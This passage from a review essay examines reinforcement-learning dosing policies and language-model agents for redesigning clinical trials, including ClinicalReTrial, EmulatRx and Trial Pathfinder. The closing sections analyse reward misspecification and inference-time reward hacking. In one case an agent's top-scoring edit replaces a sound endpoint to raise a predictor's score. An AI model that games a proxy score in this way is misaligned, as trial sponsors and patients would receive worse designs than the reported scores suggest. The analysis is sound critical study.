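With the penalty, the policy gave unsafe doses to about a third fewer patients than BOIN did. It also recommended a dose above the MTD in 16% to 17% of trials, compared with 22% for BOIN, but it correctly identified the MTD two or three percentage points less often. Without the penalty, the policy was about as accurate as CRM but gave unsafe doses to more patients. Neither version did better than the conventional designs on both accuracy and safety, and Yuan writes that the results "do not establish superiority over conventional dose-finding designs".

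The version with the penalty may still appeal to a sponsor who cares most about the trial's participants. But conventional designs can be made more cautious too, for example by lowering BOIN's boundaries, and Yuan reports only one setting for each. The study therefore doesn't show whether a version of BOIN that caused only seven DLTs per trial would be more or less accurate than the network.

A policy's performance also depends on the random choices made during training, which are determined by a number called the seed. At one of the two training speeds, five policies that differed only in their seeds chose correctly in 53.8% to 58.1% of trials. That spread is wider than the average gap between the penalised policies and BOIN, and much wider than the chance variation in a test of 5,000 trials, which is well under one percentage point. Longer training didn't help, since performance levelled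 off well before the end. Anyone who wanted to use such a policy would have to test the particular network they had trained, because good results from another network with the same settings are little evidence that theirs works well.

Some technical settings also affect patients, including batch size, which an ethics committee would not think to ask about. When Yuan raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024 trials and kept the penalty, the share of patients at unsafe doses fell from 18.1% to 14.9%, but the share of trials wrongly stopped rose from 2.6% to 4.4%.

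The penalised policy did worse as the number of doses grew. With eight or ten dose levels, it chose the correct dose less often than the conventional designs and became increasingly cautious. The reward may be part of the reason. A ten-dose trial enrols 60 patients and so tends to have more DLTs than a four-dose trial with 24, but the reward for a correct choice is the same in both, so the penalties count for more in the larger trial. If this contributed to the worse results, using the same penalty for trials of every size was a poor choice.

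A more serious problem is that the policy has no overdose rule. BOIN and the other conventional designs exclude a dose after enough toxicity, whereas Yuan's network can return to a dose that has already harmed several patients if its training favours that. The simulations also assume that doctors know every outcome in a cohort before choosing the next dose, and the test drugs came from the same generator as the training drugs.

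### A reward for accuracy alone

Matsuura's phase I study used a reward of 1 for naming the right maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and 0 for anything else, with no penalty for dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). The simulated trials had six doses, up to 36 patients and a target DLT rate of 25%. The agent could also end the trial and declare any dose to be the MTD, so the network made the final choice as well. It trained on about 3 million simulated trials based on 20 invented toxicity patterns.

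Matsuura then tested the policy on ten patterns against six conventional designs, including 3+3, CRM and BOIN. The policy chose the right dose more often than the conventional designs in five patterns, mostly those where the MTD was one of the higher doses. It did slightly worse in two patterns where the MTD was the lowest or second-lowest dose. On average, it caused 2.5 more DLTs per trial than the other methods.

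Matsuura argues that the policy's strength suits real trials, because teams often include several low doses they expect to be safe. That is reasonable when those doses are as safe as the team expects. If the drug is more toxic than expected, the MTD will be near the bottom of the range, where the policy has no advantage in accuracy and its tendency to try higher doses is most dangerous.

In one simulated trial, two of nine patients had a DLT at level 1, none of three at level 2 and one of three at level 3. The policy then raised the dose to level 4, although the observed rate at level 3 was 33%, above the target. This is defensible if only accuracy matters, because one DLT in three patients is weak evidence against going higher. If the true rate at a dose is 25%, a cohort of three is as likely to have one DLT as none. Matsuura doubts that clinicians would accept the decision. That doubt is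 reasonable, because the next three patients would bear the risk.

Matsuura also added safety rules by hand. The modified policy could not raise the dose when the DLT rate at the current level was above the target, and could not stay at that level when the rate was more than double the target. These rules reduced the number of DLTs to about that of one of the conventional designs. In three of the ten patterns, however, the modified policy was less accurate and chose a dose above the MTD more often, which moved some of the risk from participants to patients in later trials. Fewer patients had received the higher doses, so there was less evidence about which of them were too toxic.

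The gain in accuracy also depended on which drugs the agent was trained on. In all 20 training patterns, the MTD stands out because the next dose up has a DLT rate of at least 35%. When Matsuura trained on patterns from a more general random generator, the policy was no more accurate than the conventional designs on realistic drugs. Matsuura suggests that the generator produced too many unrealistic patterns. Whoever picks the training patterns therefore makes a judgment about what drugs are like, much as the designers of a CRM trial do when they write down their guesses, though the CRM guesses are only six numbers and a reviewer can see them in the protocol.

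*Optimal Dose Escalation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Matsuura, 2025) documents a free R package for training policies of this kind. The user enters the number of doses, the target DLT rate, the sample size and the cohort size, and the package trains a network. Users can also supply their own training patterns. During a trial, staff could enter the numbers of patients and DLTs at each dose, and the package would return an action: go down, stay, go up, or stop and declare either an MTD or that there is none. However, the package optimizes only for correct selection, and the manual lists no setting for a toxicity penalty, which Matsuura's thesis had left for future work.

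### Four rewards for one phase II trial

In phase II, researchers often want to know how a drug's benefit changes with the dose. Matsuura, Honda and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal adaptive allocation using deep reinforcement learning in a dose‐response study*, trained agents to divide 150 simulated patients among doses of 0 (a placebo), 2, 4, 6 and 8 mg. The first 50 patients were split equally. After that, the agent decided how to allocate each group of ten, based on the results so far. The aim was to find the smallest dose that improved on the placebo by 1.3 points on an outcome scale. The problem did not include toxicity.

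The same set-up, with a million training trials each time, produced four different rules because the researchers used four different rewards:

- power, with a reward of 1 if the trial detected that benefit changes with dose;
- curve type, with a reward of 1 if the analysis identified the right kind of curve;
- target dose, with a reward of 1 if the estimated dose would give a benefit within 10% of the required one;
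- curve error, with a reward of 1 minus twice the average error in the estimated benefit at each dose.

Each rule did better than equal allocation on the measure it was trained for, after the researchers tightened the significance level to control the type I error rate. But the rule trained for power was worse than equal allocation at finding the target dose.

The best way to detect that a drug has an effect is to put half the patients on placebo and half on the dose with the largest effect. The power rule moved towards this split by assigning extra patients to 0 and 8 mg. Two of the simulated drugs have the same benefit at 8 mg, 1.65 points. The benefit of one rises in a straight line and reaches 1.3 points at 6.3 mg. The benefit of the other rises quickly and then levels off, so 2 mg is enough to reach 1.3 points. A trial with patients only at 0 and 8 mg would have excellent power for both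 drugs but would not distinguish between them. The sponsor would go into phase III confident that the drug worked but with little idea of how much to give.

The rule trained on curve error did well on most measures, presumably because an accurate curve helps with every other aim. Matsuura and colleagues recommend it when a team has no single priority. To confirm that its advantage came from reacting to results, they tested a fixed design with the same average number of patients at each dose, which did no better than equal allocation.

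The researchers trained all four rules on three kinds of curve: a straight line, one that levels off and one shaped like an S. They also tested the rules on an exponential curve, where the benefit rises from about 0.2 points at 6 mg to 1.65 at 8 mg. The two rules trained on curve type and curve error did badly, and the curve-error rule lost much of its power. Both had tended to assign extra patients to 2 mg, which helps to identify a curve that levels off early but reveals almost nothing about an exponential one. When the researchers added the exponential curve to the curve-error rule's training, it performed well on that curve and no worse on the others, but this approach only works for curves that researchers think to include.

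### Putting a limit on each dose

Some researchers build a hard limit on toxicity into the dosing rule, and its effect depends heavily on what it applies to. In *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) aim to maximise benefit to participants while keeping the trial's average toxicity below a threshold with high probability. The trial can therefore stay below the threshold even if a few patients receive a dangerous dose, as long as many others receive a very safe one. Their method also begins by giving every dose once, including the highest, before any evidence about toxicity is available.

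Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*, say that nobody could use a start like that in practice. Their own method, SAFE-T, applies the limit to each patient's dose. It learns from the trial's own results instead of practising in a simulator beforehand. A flexible statistical model, called a Gaussian process, gives each dose an estimated toxicity μ and a measure of uncertainty σ. The method allows a dose only if

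μ + νσ ≤ ρ

where ρ is the toxicity limit, on the model's own scale, and ν sets the safety margin. A dose that seems safe on thin evidence can fail this test because σ is large.

SAFE-T starts with the lowest dose and never skips a level that a group of patients hasn't tried. In the first stage, it moves up to the highest dose that passes the test, or gathers more data on the doses with the least certain estimates. In the second stage, it looks for the most effective of the permitted doses. If no dose passes the test for a set number of patients, the trial stops. The method also keeps separate estimates for groups named in advance, such as men and women, but uses results from one group to inform the estimates for the other.

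Chien and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every dose SAFE-T gives will be within the limit. The proof assumes that the true toxicity curve has the form used in the model and that the method's approximations are accurate. The first assumption matters a great deal early in a trial. When three patients have taken a dose without a DLT, the data alone can't rule out a true DLT rate of 60%, so a rule that raises the dose at that point relies mostly on its designers' assumptions.

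In simulations of 51 patients, SAFE-T broke the limit less often than 3+3, CRM and an earlier learning method, or about as often as the best of them, in 16 of 18 patterns of toxicity and benefit. It also recommended better doses in most cases. The 3+3 design was sometimes safer, partly because it stops readily. A variant of SAFE-T that could choose any dose within a range gave about a quarter of patients in some groups doses above the limit in two of four test patterns. The proof did not apply to the simulated drugs, because they were not generated from the model's assumptions, and it might not apply to a real drug either.

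Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, measures toxicity on a continuous scale and estimates how it rises with dose by adding up many simple step functions, known as trees, so that the estimate never falls as the dose rises. Lee chooses each dose with an older rule, escalation with overdose control (EWOC), which sets the probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose at 5% under the current model. The dose can also rise by no more than 3.5 units at a time, and the trial stops after the fifth dose-limiting toxicity.

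The probability in EWOC is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. In simulations with 45 patients, Lee applied the same 5% rule with five different models. When toxicity rose exponentially with dose, trials averaged 0.7 DLTs with one of the tree models and 5.7 with a straight-line model. The cap on dose increases doesn't depend on a model. Lee's trials start at a dose of 6, and the true MTD is 50. With steps of at most 3.5, the first 39 patients can't get more than 48, so at most six of the 45 can get a dose above the MTD, even if the model is completely wrong.

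Such a cap can keep a small trial from reaching the right dose. A trial with only 30 patients could not go above a dose of 37.5, so the dose it recommended would be at least 25% too low however well the model worked. The protocol Lee tested also never lets the dose go down, which is harder to defend. If the results show that the current dose is too toxic, the next cohort still gets it, and this continues until the fifth DLT or the end of enrolment. Lee's software lets users turn this second restriction off, and any real trial should do so.

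Lee adds planning to these limits with a method called rollout. Before each cohort, the method compares up to five doses between the current one and the one EWOC proposes. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the trial at least 1,000 times, with EWOC choosing the later doses. It then picks the candidate with the lowest average loss, a weighted sum of DLTs, patients dosed above the MTD and error in the final dose. Since no candidate is higher than EWOC's proposal, planning can only make the next step smaller.

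With the usual cap of 3.5 and equal weights, rollout lowered the average number of DLTs per trial from 0.32 to 0.13, while the error in the final dose rose from 1.3% to 1.9%. With a cap of 7, DLTs fell from 1.36 to 0.12, and the error rose from 0.9% to 2.1%. So rollout was most useful where the fixed cap was looser. Lee proves that rollout's expected loss is never greater than EWOC's if it is calculated exactly, but the proof does not cover estimates from a limited number of simulations. The test was also easy, since the drug's toxicity rose in a straight line and Lee tried rollout only with a straight-line model, because updating the tree models thousands of times per decision takes too long.

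No one has compared these methods directly with Yuan's policy, but a designer could combine them by having a network propose each dose and a separate rule like BOIN's block any dose with too much observed toxicity. Matsuura's experience suggests that the designer should train the network with the rule in place, so that it learns to find the MTD within those limits instead of having some of its choices overruled afterwards.

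### Use in real trials

None of these studies dosed real patients with a rule trained by reinforcement learning, and it is unclear whether any trial has. Their evidence comes from simulated patients and, in a few cases, data from earlier trials. Lee, for example, applied the five models to published results for a drug given before brain tumour surgery and got final doses of 80 to 100 mg/m², close to the 100 mg/m² reported by the original investigators. This is a check on the models, but no patient's dose depended on it. Reinforcement learning has been used in real trials of phone apps, as Gazi and colleagues describe, but a bad choice there usually means an unhelpful message.

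Matsuura expects doctors to treat the network's output as a recommendation and settle each dose in discussion with the clinical team. This is sensible, and teams that use CRM can do the same. But it weakens the evidence from simulation, because the accuracy and DLT counts in these studies come from simulated trials that follow the rule every time. If doctors overrule the network whenever it recommends raising the dose after a DLT, the trial will probably be safer than the simulations predicted, but also less accurate. The designers won't know by how much unless they simulate the doctors' decisions too.

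## Agents that rewrite a written protocol

An agent that edits a written protocol has far more possible actions than a dosing rule, because it can delete, reword or add almost any sentence. The next cohort soon shows whether a dosing choice was bad, but the trial that would show whether an edit helped may take years. Developers therefore need a quick substitute for the trial's result. ClinicalReTrial, the most fully described of these agents, uses a model that predicts the trial's outcome. EmulatRx and Trial Pathfinder use the records of previously treated patients.

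### How ClinicalReTrial redesigns a failed trial

*ClinicalReTrial* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the protocol of a failed trial and searches for a version that scores higher on an outcome predictor. The search runs for up to five rounds, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, writes the edits.

Each round starts with a diagnosis, for which the system is given the reason the trial failed (poor enrolment, side effects or lack of efficacy). It labels each eligibility criterion as a barrier to taking part, a safety exclusion, a basic definition of who the trial is for, or an "enrichment" rule that selects patients likely to respond. It then recommends what to delete, modify or add, and gives each recommendation a confidence score. Someone planning a new trial wouldn't know how it would fail, so in this form the system is mainly useful for redesigning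 trials that have already failed.

Next, the language model writes several versions of each edit. If a rule slows enrolment, it might propose deleting the rule or shortening a waiting period. If a trial failed on safety, it might propose halving the dose or splitting it into two smaller doses.

A language model then acts as a safety judge and discards edits that it classifies as unsafe. It can look up the drug's known toxicities, the usual diagnostic criteria for the disease and abstracts of medical papers. Its paper search has a date limit so that it can't look up the trial's outcome.

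The predictor scores combinations of the surviving edits. Six passages with three new versions each, plus the option of leaving each passage unchanged, make 4,096 possible protocols. If there are fewer than 1,000 combinations, the system scores them all. Otherwise it uses beam search, which builds combinations step by step and keeps only the best eight each time.

Xing and colleagues trained the predictor on 20,769 past trials, with a separate model for each type of failure. About three quarters of its 6,173 inputs represent text, such as eligibility criteria and dosing instructions. The rest describe the drug molecule, the disease and a few basic facts about the trial. The predictor estimates how likely a protocol is to succeed from its resemblance to earlier ones, without simulating patients. The reward is the increase in that estimate compared with the original protocol.

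### Credit for a single edit

Because the predictor scores whole protocols, the system calculates a separate reward for each edit m:

r(m) = E[p(T′) when T′ contains m] − E[p(T′) when T′ does not contain m]

Here T′ is a candidate protocol, p(T′) is its predicted probability of success, and E is the average over the candidates the system has scored.

Suppose there are two possible edits, and the predictor gives 0.50 to the original protocol, 0.56 with edit A alone, 0.49 with edit B alone and 0.57 with both. Protocols with A average 0.565 and those without it average 0.495, so A's credit is 0.07. Protocols with and without B both average 0.53, so B gets no credit, although it raises the prediction by 0.01 when A is present and lowers it by 0.01 when A is absent.

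The formula is less reliable when the system hasn't scored every combination. If beam search never tries B alone, the only protocol containing B also contains A. That protocol scores 0.57 and the other two average 0.53, so the formula gives B 0.04, nearly all of it because of A.

### Learning without training

The system stores these rewards and uses them in the next round. When the language model rewrites a criterion again, its prompt includes earlier attempts labelled from "excellent" to "bad", plus any that the judge banned. The best edits also go into a pool for reuse in new combinations. After finishing a trial, the language model summarizes what worked, and this summary guides the first round on the next trial.

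None of this changes the weights of GPT-4o-mini, the internal numbers that training would adjust. The model behaves differently because its prompt changes. ClinicalReTrial is therefore better described as a search guided by rewards than as reinforcement learning in the strict sense. PPO trains Yuan's dosing network to make well-rewarded choices more likely, but ClinicalReTrial has no learning algorithm that does this for edits, and the language model may not follow the examples in its prompt. One could still count the prompt as part of the policy, in which case the policy does change.

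In the abstract of the first version, posted on 1 January 2026, Xing, Xia and colleagues describe the system as "self-evolving" and "reward-driven" but don't mention reinforcement learning. The description is fair if "self-evolving" means that the system keeps notes. The notes have an advantage over trained weights because a reviewer can read them and see why the system favours certain edits. Using notes instead of trained weights makes little difference to safety, though, because the system still picks whichever permitted protocol scores highest.

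### Results on 60 failed trials

Xing and colleagues tested the system on 60 failed trials, 20 each for enrolment, safety and efficacy failures. In the current version of the paper, the average predicted probability of success rose from 0.705 to 0.779, and 34 of the 60 redesigned protocols passed the predictor's threshold for success. The pass rate was 65% for enrolment, 25% for safety and 80% for efficacy. Each redesign cost an average of $0.156. The first version reported a smaller average gain of 5.7 percentage points, with 50 of the 60 protocols improved.

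These numbers are all predictions. All 60 trials had failed, yet the predictor gave the original protocols an average success probability of about 70%, so a prediction of success is weak evidence by itself. The system also picks the highest-scoring of what may be thousands of candidates, which would raise the score somewhat even if the differences between them were mostly noise.

The 80% pass rate for efficacy failures is the hardest to believe. Xing and colleagues write that changing a protocol sometimes can't fix a failed drug, and it would be surprising if most of these trials failed because of a faulty protocol rather than an ineffective drug.

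An earlier experiment on ten enrolment failures tested whether the stored examples matter. After five rounds, the full system raised the predicted probability by an average of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 3.8 without the memory and 4.5 without the pool of reusable edits. The memory therefore helps the system raise its score, but trials that sponsors later redesigned provide better evidence about the edits themselves.

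### Comparing the edits with real redesigns

Mapracorat is an anti-inflammatory eye drop that Bausch & Lomb tested in patients recovering from cataract surgery. According to Xing and colleagues, a phase III trial registered in 2011 failed because enrolment was too slow, and the company ran a redesigned trial successfully the following year. The first protocol required patients with cataracts in both eyes to postpone surgery on the second eye until the study ended. The company and the agent both dropped this rule. They also added a requirement for a minimum number of inflammatory cells in the front of the eye after surgery, so that every patient would have inflammation for the drug to reduce.

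The agent didn't match the company's new safety rules, which excluded patients who had significant pain or inflammation at screening or an active disease of the outer eye. It tried some related rules, but they lowered the predicted probability of success.

The agent may have had help with its two matches on the main changes. The paper's appendix prints the agent's prompts, and their worked examples include the same waiting rule, described as having "no medical justification", and a suggestion to require the same level of inflammatory cells. If those examples were in the prompts during the test, the agent already had both answers, but Xing and colleagues may have filled in the templates afterwards as illustrations. GPT-4o-mini had also probably learned something about the redesigned trial in training, since the trial's registry entry had been public for years. A date limit on literature searches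 can't remove that information from the model.

The agent's record on three other trials is more mixed.

| Failed trial | What the sponsor changed | What the agent matched | What the agent missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brivaracetam for epilepsy | Let patients stay on their existing drugs; added a placebo group; raised the doses; required frequent seizures before entry | Higher doses | Never considered letting patients stay on their existing drugs |
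| Dexmedetomidine nasal spray after bunion surgery | Went from 95 patients in three groups to 168 in two; ended dosing at 48 hours | Identified too few patients as the cause; usually dropped the lower dose | Proposed no increase in patients; kept the extra dosing; replaced a suitable endpoint |
| Exparel, a long-acting anaesthetic, after abdominal surgery | Halved the dose; measured drug levels in the blood; moved to tonsil surgery; cut exclusions | Halved the dose; measured drug levels | Stayed with abdominal surgery, where the bleeding had occurred; added exclusions |

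The sponsor's redesign of the dexmedetomidine trial put about 2.65 times as many patients in each group. The agent also correctly concluded that the first trial was too small, although its suggested total of 100 patients would barely have helped. The system can't change the sample size, so the predictor never received this recommendation.

Instead, the highest-scoring edit in every run replaced the endpoint, a measure of pain relief over 48 hours. The agent had described that endpoint as appropriate in its diagnosis. The replacements included a measure over only 24 hours and scores that mixed pain with patient satisfaction. A sponsor who chose the highest-scoring edit would have replaced a sound endpoint and left the trial too small.

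The reward was also too low for a good edit to the epilepsy trial. The agent proposed admitting only patients with at least four seizures a month, which is about what the sponsor later required. A trial can't measure a reduction if patients have too few seizures at the start. The predictor ranked this edit last of seven, with a gain of 0.001. The agent also proposed a control group to replace an unrealistic comparison with a fixed benchmark from past studies, but its endpoint proposals failed the validation step.

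Some of the agent's apparent insight comes from standing instructions in its prompts. For any safety failure, it is told to cut the dose by 25% to 50% and to favour a small study of drug levels and safety, the two changes it matched in the Exparel trial. For efficacy failures, it is told to raise the dose, switch to a more feasible endpoint and add tests that select likely responders. In an earlier run on dexmedetomidine, the agent followed this advice too closely and proposed three new screening tests. The judge rejected one. Xing and colleagues estimated that each of the other two would have excluded at least 80% of patients. If those two were unrelated, only about 4% would have passed both.

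The worked example for dose cuts contains errors. The prompt requires the agent to keep at least 60% of the original dose intensity, but the first sample answer cuts the dose from 100 mg a day to 50 mg. It also predicts that severe liver toxicity will fall from 25% to below 8%, assuming that toxicity rises linearly with dose. If toxicity were proportional to dose, halving the dose would reduce it only to 12.5%. A language model that copies the style of this example will make confident numerical predictions from weak reasoning.

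### Edits that the safety judge blocked

When editing the protocol for a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, the agent proposed excluding anyone with moderately reduced kidney function. The judge rejected the edit as too broad and poorly matched to the trial's main dangers, but didn't supply a better rule. The side effects recorded in the trial included heart attacks, and the guidelines that the judge retrieved emphasised heart and circulation risks in people with diabetes. Rejecting the edit was sensible because many people with type 2 diabetes have weak kidneys, and excluding them would have made the results less useful.

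In a trial of labetalol for high blood pressure in pregnancy, the judge kept a rule that excluded women with persistent asthma. Removing it would have made enrolment easier, but labetalol can narrow the airways. The judge also rejected a proposal to diagnose high blood pressure from a single severe reading, since standard practice is to repeat the measurement.

It doesn't catch everything. In a trial of stannsoporfin, a drug for jaundice in newborns, the highest-scoring edit weakened an exclusion meant to protect against heart problems.

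Xing and colleagues don't report any new trial that used the agent's edits. They describe the system as an aid for human designers and say it needs prospective validation with sponsors before anyone deploys it.

### EmulatRx and evidence from patient records

A predictor like ClinicalReTrial's has no data on how individual patients fared. Researchers can get that data from hospital records and use it to estimate what a trial would have found. In a method called target trial emulation, they write down a trial's protocol, find past patients who would have qualified, and compare those who received the treatment with similar patients who didn't.

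EmulatRx automates this process with five language-model agents, according to Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design*, which reports on a July 2026 paper in Nature Communications. A "Trialist" extracts eligibility criteria, treatments and outcomes from earlier trials, and an "Informatician" turns them into database queries. A "Clinician" checks that the design makes medical sense, a "Statistician" estimates the treatment's effect, and a "Supervisor" coordinates the others. Researchers can follow the agents' messages, pause the work and correct a decision.

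*TrialGenie* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes in more technical detail what appears to be an earlier version, with the same five agents. The agents may loosen a criterion if too few patients in the records qualify, or replace a measurement that the records lack. In one example, many patients have no result for lactate, a blood chemical that rises in severe illness, so the agents agree to use a different blood measure. Such changes allow the analysis to continue, but they can also produce a protocol that suits the database better than it suits the trial.

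The researchers tested the Statistician on 1,000 invented patients for whom they knew the true treatment effect. They measured effects as hazard ratios, which compare death rates in two groups over time. A ratio below 1 means that treated patients die at a lower rate. When the true ratio was 0.5, the system estimated 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.74, which excludes the true value. It estimated 1.75 for a true ratio of 2, and 2.81 for a true ratio of 3. All three estimates understate the size of the effect, although Li, Pan and colleagues call the results reliable. The estimates were identical with four different language models, but this is limited evidence of reliability because all four chose the same way of matching patients and so fed the same data into the same kind of analysis.

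Real records are harder to interpret because doctors decide who gets treated. In an emulated trial of hydrocortisone for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, treated patients died at a somewhat higher rate (hazard ratio 1.20), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the published summary of the run, the Clinician agent suggests that there was no real effect or that the sample was too small. Another explanation is that doctors gave hydrocortisone to sicker patients. The system tries to adjust for such differences, but it can only use what the records contain. A sponsor who trusted the estimate might abandon a useful treatment.

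The system also looks for subgroups when a treatment shows no overall effect. In an emulated trial of dialysis and similar treatments for severe kidney injury, the agents split patients by sex, age, lactate and sodium, and found nothing significant. That was the right outcome for a search that can easily produce false positives. With eight subgroups and a 5% error rate in each, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in three if the tests are independent. Basing a new trial's eligibility criteria on a false positive would be a mistake.

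TrialGenie comes closer than ClinicalReTrial to training a language model by reinforcement learning to write protocols. Experts rate the agents' outputs from 1 to 5, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and PPO adjusts the language model to raise the predicted rating. When experts rank outputs instead, a related method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model using the rankings. Rewarding expert approval rather than predicted success avoids some of the odd incentives in ClinicalReTrial, but protocols that experts approve of can still fail.

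Li, Pan and colleagues evaluated the individual agents by comparing existing language models, without measuring what this training adds. GPT-4o did best in most of those comparisons, but OpenAI doesn't give outsiders the access to the model's weights that PPO would need. Weill Cornell Medicine says EmulatRx learns from experts' corrections, but doesn't explain how.

The published tests of EmulatRx use past trials and existing records. EmulatRx reproduced many of the treatment effects earlier trials had found, but Weill Cornell Medicine doesn't mention any new trial based on EmulatRx's proposals. Its developers say it needs validation in other health systems before clinical or commercial use.

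### Trial Pathfinder and looser eligibility criteria

Trial Pathfinder does a narrower job, and the case for its main finding is clearer. James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University developed the open-source program (Siranosian, 2022, *A conversation with James Zou*). In 2021, Liu and colleagues used it to examine eligibility criteria in completed trials of drugs for non-small cell lung cancer, the most common form of lung cancer. It emulates the same trial many times from patient records, each time with different criteria, and calculates the hazard ratio for survival. It doesn't write text or use reinforcement learning.

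The program judges each criterion by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that criterion, taken over every possible order of adding the criteria. Suppose the ratio is 0.76 with no criteria, 0.77 with only a blood-test rule, 0.74 with only a fitness rule, and 0.77 with both. Adding the blood-test rule first raises the ratio by 0.01, and adding it second raises it by 0.03, so its Shapley value is +0.02. The fitness rule's value is −0.01. The blood-test rule excludes patients and makes the drug look slightly worse, so it is a good candidate for removal. TrialGenie uses the same method to assess eligibility criteria.

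*Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises the lung cancer results. Only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments in ordinary care would have met the original trials' criteria. Some common criteria, including laboratory test results, barely affected the estimated benefit. Choosing criteria from the data doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05, so the drugs looked slightly more effective in the wider group.

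This is better evidence for loosening a criterion than a rise in ClinicalReTrial's score, because it comes from people who took the drug despite failing the criterion. It is still biased, because doctors chose which of those patients to treat and probably picked the ones who seemed strong enough. A trial that admitted everyone with the same blood results might enrol frailer people. Survival also doesn't capture side effects that make patients ill without killing them, and many laboratory limits exist to prevent those side effects, so any criterion that looks unnecessary for survival needs a separate check for toxicity.

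The later paper *TRIALSCOPE* (Schneider, 2025) supports the general approach. It reports on a system that uses language models to extract patient data from free-text medical records, and that reproduced the results of lung and pancreatic cancer trials. But matching those results only confirms the system's estimates for patients like those in the original trials, and a designer who wants to loosen the eligibility criteria needs reliable estimates for the patients the trials excluded.

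Language models that learn from existing protocols have the opposite weakness. AutoTrial drafts eligibility criteria for new trials, and the review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes its output as fluent and clinically accurate in an evaluation on more than 70,000 trials. If "accurate" means similar to what trialists usually write, such a model will also reproduce the habits that Trial Pathfinder's results cast doubt on.

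Companies now offer similar tools. Buntz (2026), in *Recursion says its Norstella-backed real-time simulation can expand trial eligibility*, reports the drug developer Recursion's claim that simulation can widen eligibility by up to 40%. ConcertAI's *A multi-agent AI system integrating real-world data and competitive intelligence* describes agents that recommend changes to draft criteria. Two clinical scientists rated the recommendations for 30 cancer trials. Such ratings can show whether experts find a suggestion reasonable, but not whether it improves a trial.

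It is unclear whether any new trial has adopted criteria that Trial Pathfinder or its successors recommended. A sponsor could test the criteria fairly directly by enrolling everyone they allow and reporting results separately for newly eligible patients and those who would have met the old criteria. The trial would need enough newly eligible patients to reveal a difference in side effects as well as survival.

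## When a higher-scoring design is a worse trial

When ClinicalReTrial redesigned the dexmedetomidine trial, its highest-scoring edit replaced a sound endpoint and did nothing about the shortage of patients. One such result could be bad luck. But there is a general argument that any agent searching for a high score will tend to make this kind of mistake:

1. The reward omits something that matters, or measures it with error.
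2. A search for the highest reward favours designs whose errors happen to raise their scores.
3. The highest-scoring design therefore tends to be worse than its score suggests.

Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward measures and what the designers want. It is hard to imagine a trial reward without one. Even the weighted sum of power, toxicity and enrolment depends on a guess about how well the drug works, and it omits how patients fare after the trial. A design that the reward overrates can still be better than the draft it replaced. Whether the agent makes the trial worse depends on the kind of error and on how hard the agent searches.

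### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Suppose an agent has many drafts of one protocol. Their true probabilities of success average 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The scorer adds an unrelated error to each, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 4 points. If both follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, this is what happens on average when the agent picks the draft with the highest score:

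| Drafts scored | Winner's score | Winner's true probability | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | none |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.8% | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.5% | 8.0 points |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 55.8% | 10.4 points |

The scorer has no bias towards high or low scores, but the winning draft is overrated because a scoring error in its favour helped it win. Nearly two thirds of the apparent gain is error, however many drafts the agent scores. The winner from 1,000 drafts is still almost six points better than a typical draft, so a sponsor who used it would benefit, though much less than expected.

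If the errors come from running too few simulated trials, the designers can shrink them by running more. That doesn't help with an error that is the same in every run, such as a wrong assumption about the drug.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this kind of selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The paper studies systems that generate many answers and return the highest-scoring one. It proves, under fairly general assumptions, that the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as the number of generated answers grows. Quality may keep improving, as in the table, or improve and then decline.

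Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that more searching can lower true quality only if, somewhere among the top-scoring candidates, a higher score goes with lower quality. Independent scoring errors that follow a bell curve never produce this pattern. Errors that are occasionally enormous do, because an extreme score is then weak evidence of a candidate's quality, and a very large search does no better than a random choice. If the errors are largest for the worst candidates, the search can do worse than random.

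Searching through more drafts can make an agent more likely to choose a flawed protocol. Suppose one draft in 100 has an endpoint that is easy to meet but means little to patients, and the scorer ranks every such draft above all the sound ones. An agent that picks the top-scoring draft out of ten will choose a flawed one about 10% of the time. With 100 drafts this rises to 63%, and with 500 it is more than 99%. Someone who tested the agent on ten drafts at a time would mostly see good results. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a flaw confined to the top 1% of scores has little effect until the number of candidates approaches 100. Good results from a small search are therefore not enough to show that a larger one will also work well.

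### Whether a modest search and a filter are enough

A developer could reply that real agents don't search without limit, and that a filter removes the dangerous designs first. Some evidence supports the first point. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models. Each reward model chose among up to 32 answers that a language model gave to problems in areas such as mathematics, science and coding, where a computer could check the answers. Choosing from more answers rarely made the results worse, and the cases where it did were all in code generation.

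In a separate test, reward models chose among up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem. When the researchers left out the questions, one model's accuracy peaked with four answers and was six percentage points lower with 256. No model showed a clear decline when the questions were included. The missing information didn't fully explain that model's decline, since replacing the question with a placeholder largely fixed it.

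These results are only mildly reassuring for trial design. ClinicalReTrial may score a thousand combinations in one round, and its predictor estimates something much less certain than whether a mathematics answer is correct. ClinicalReTrial also carries high-scoring edits from one round into the next, whereas the theory covers candidates generated independently.

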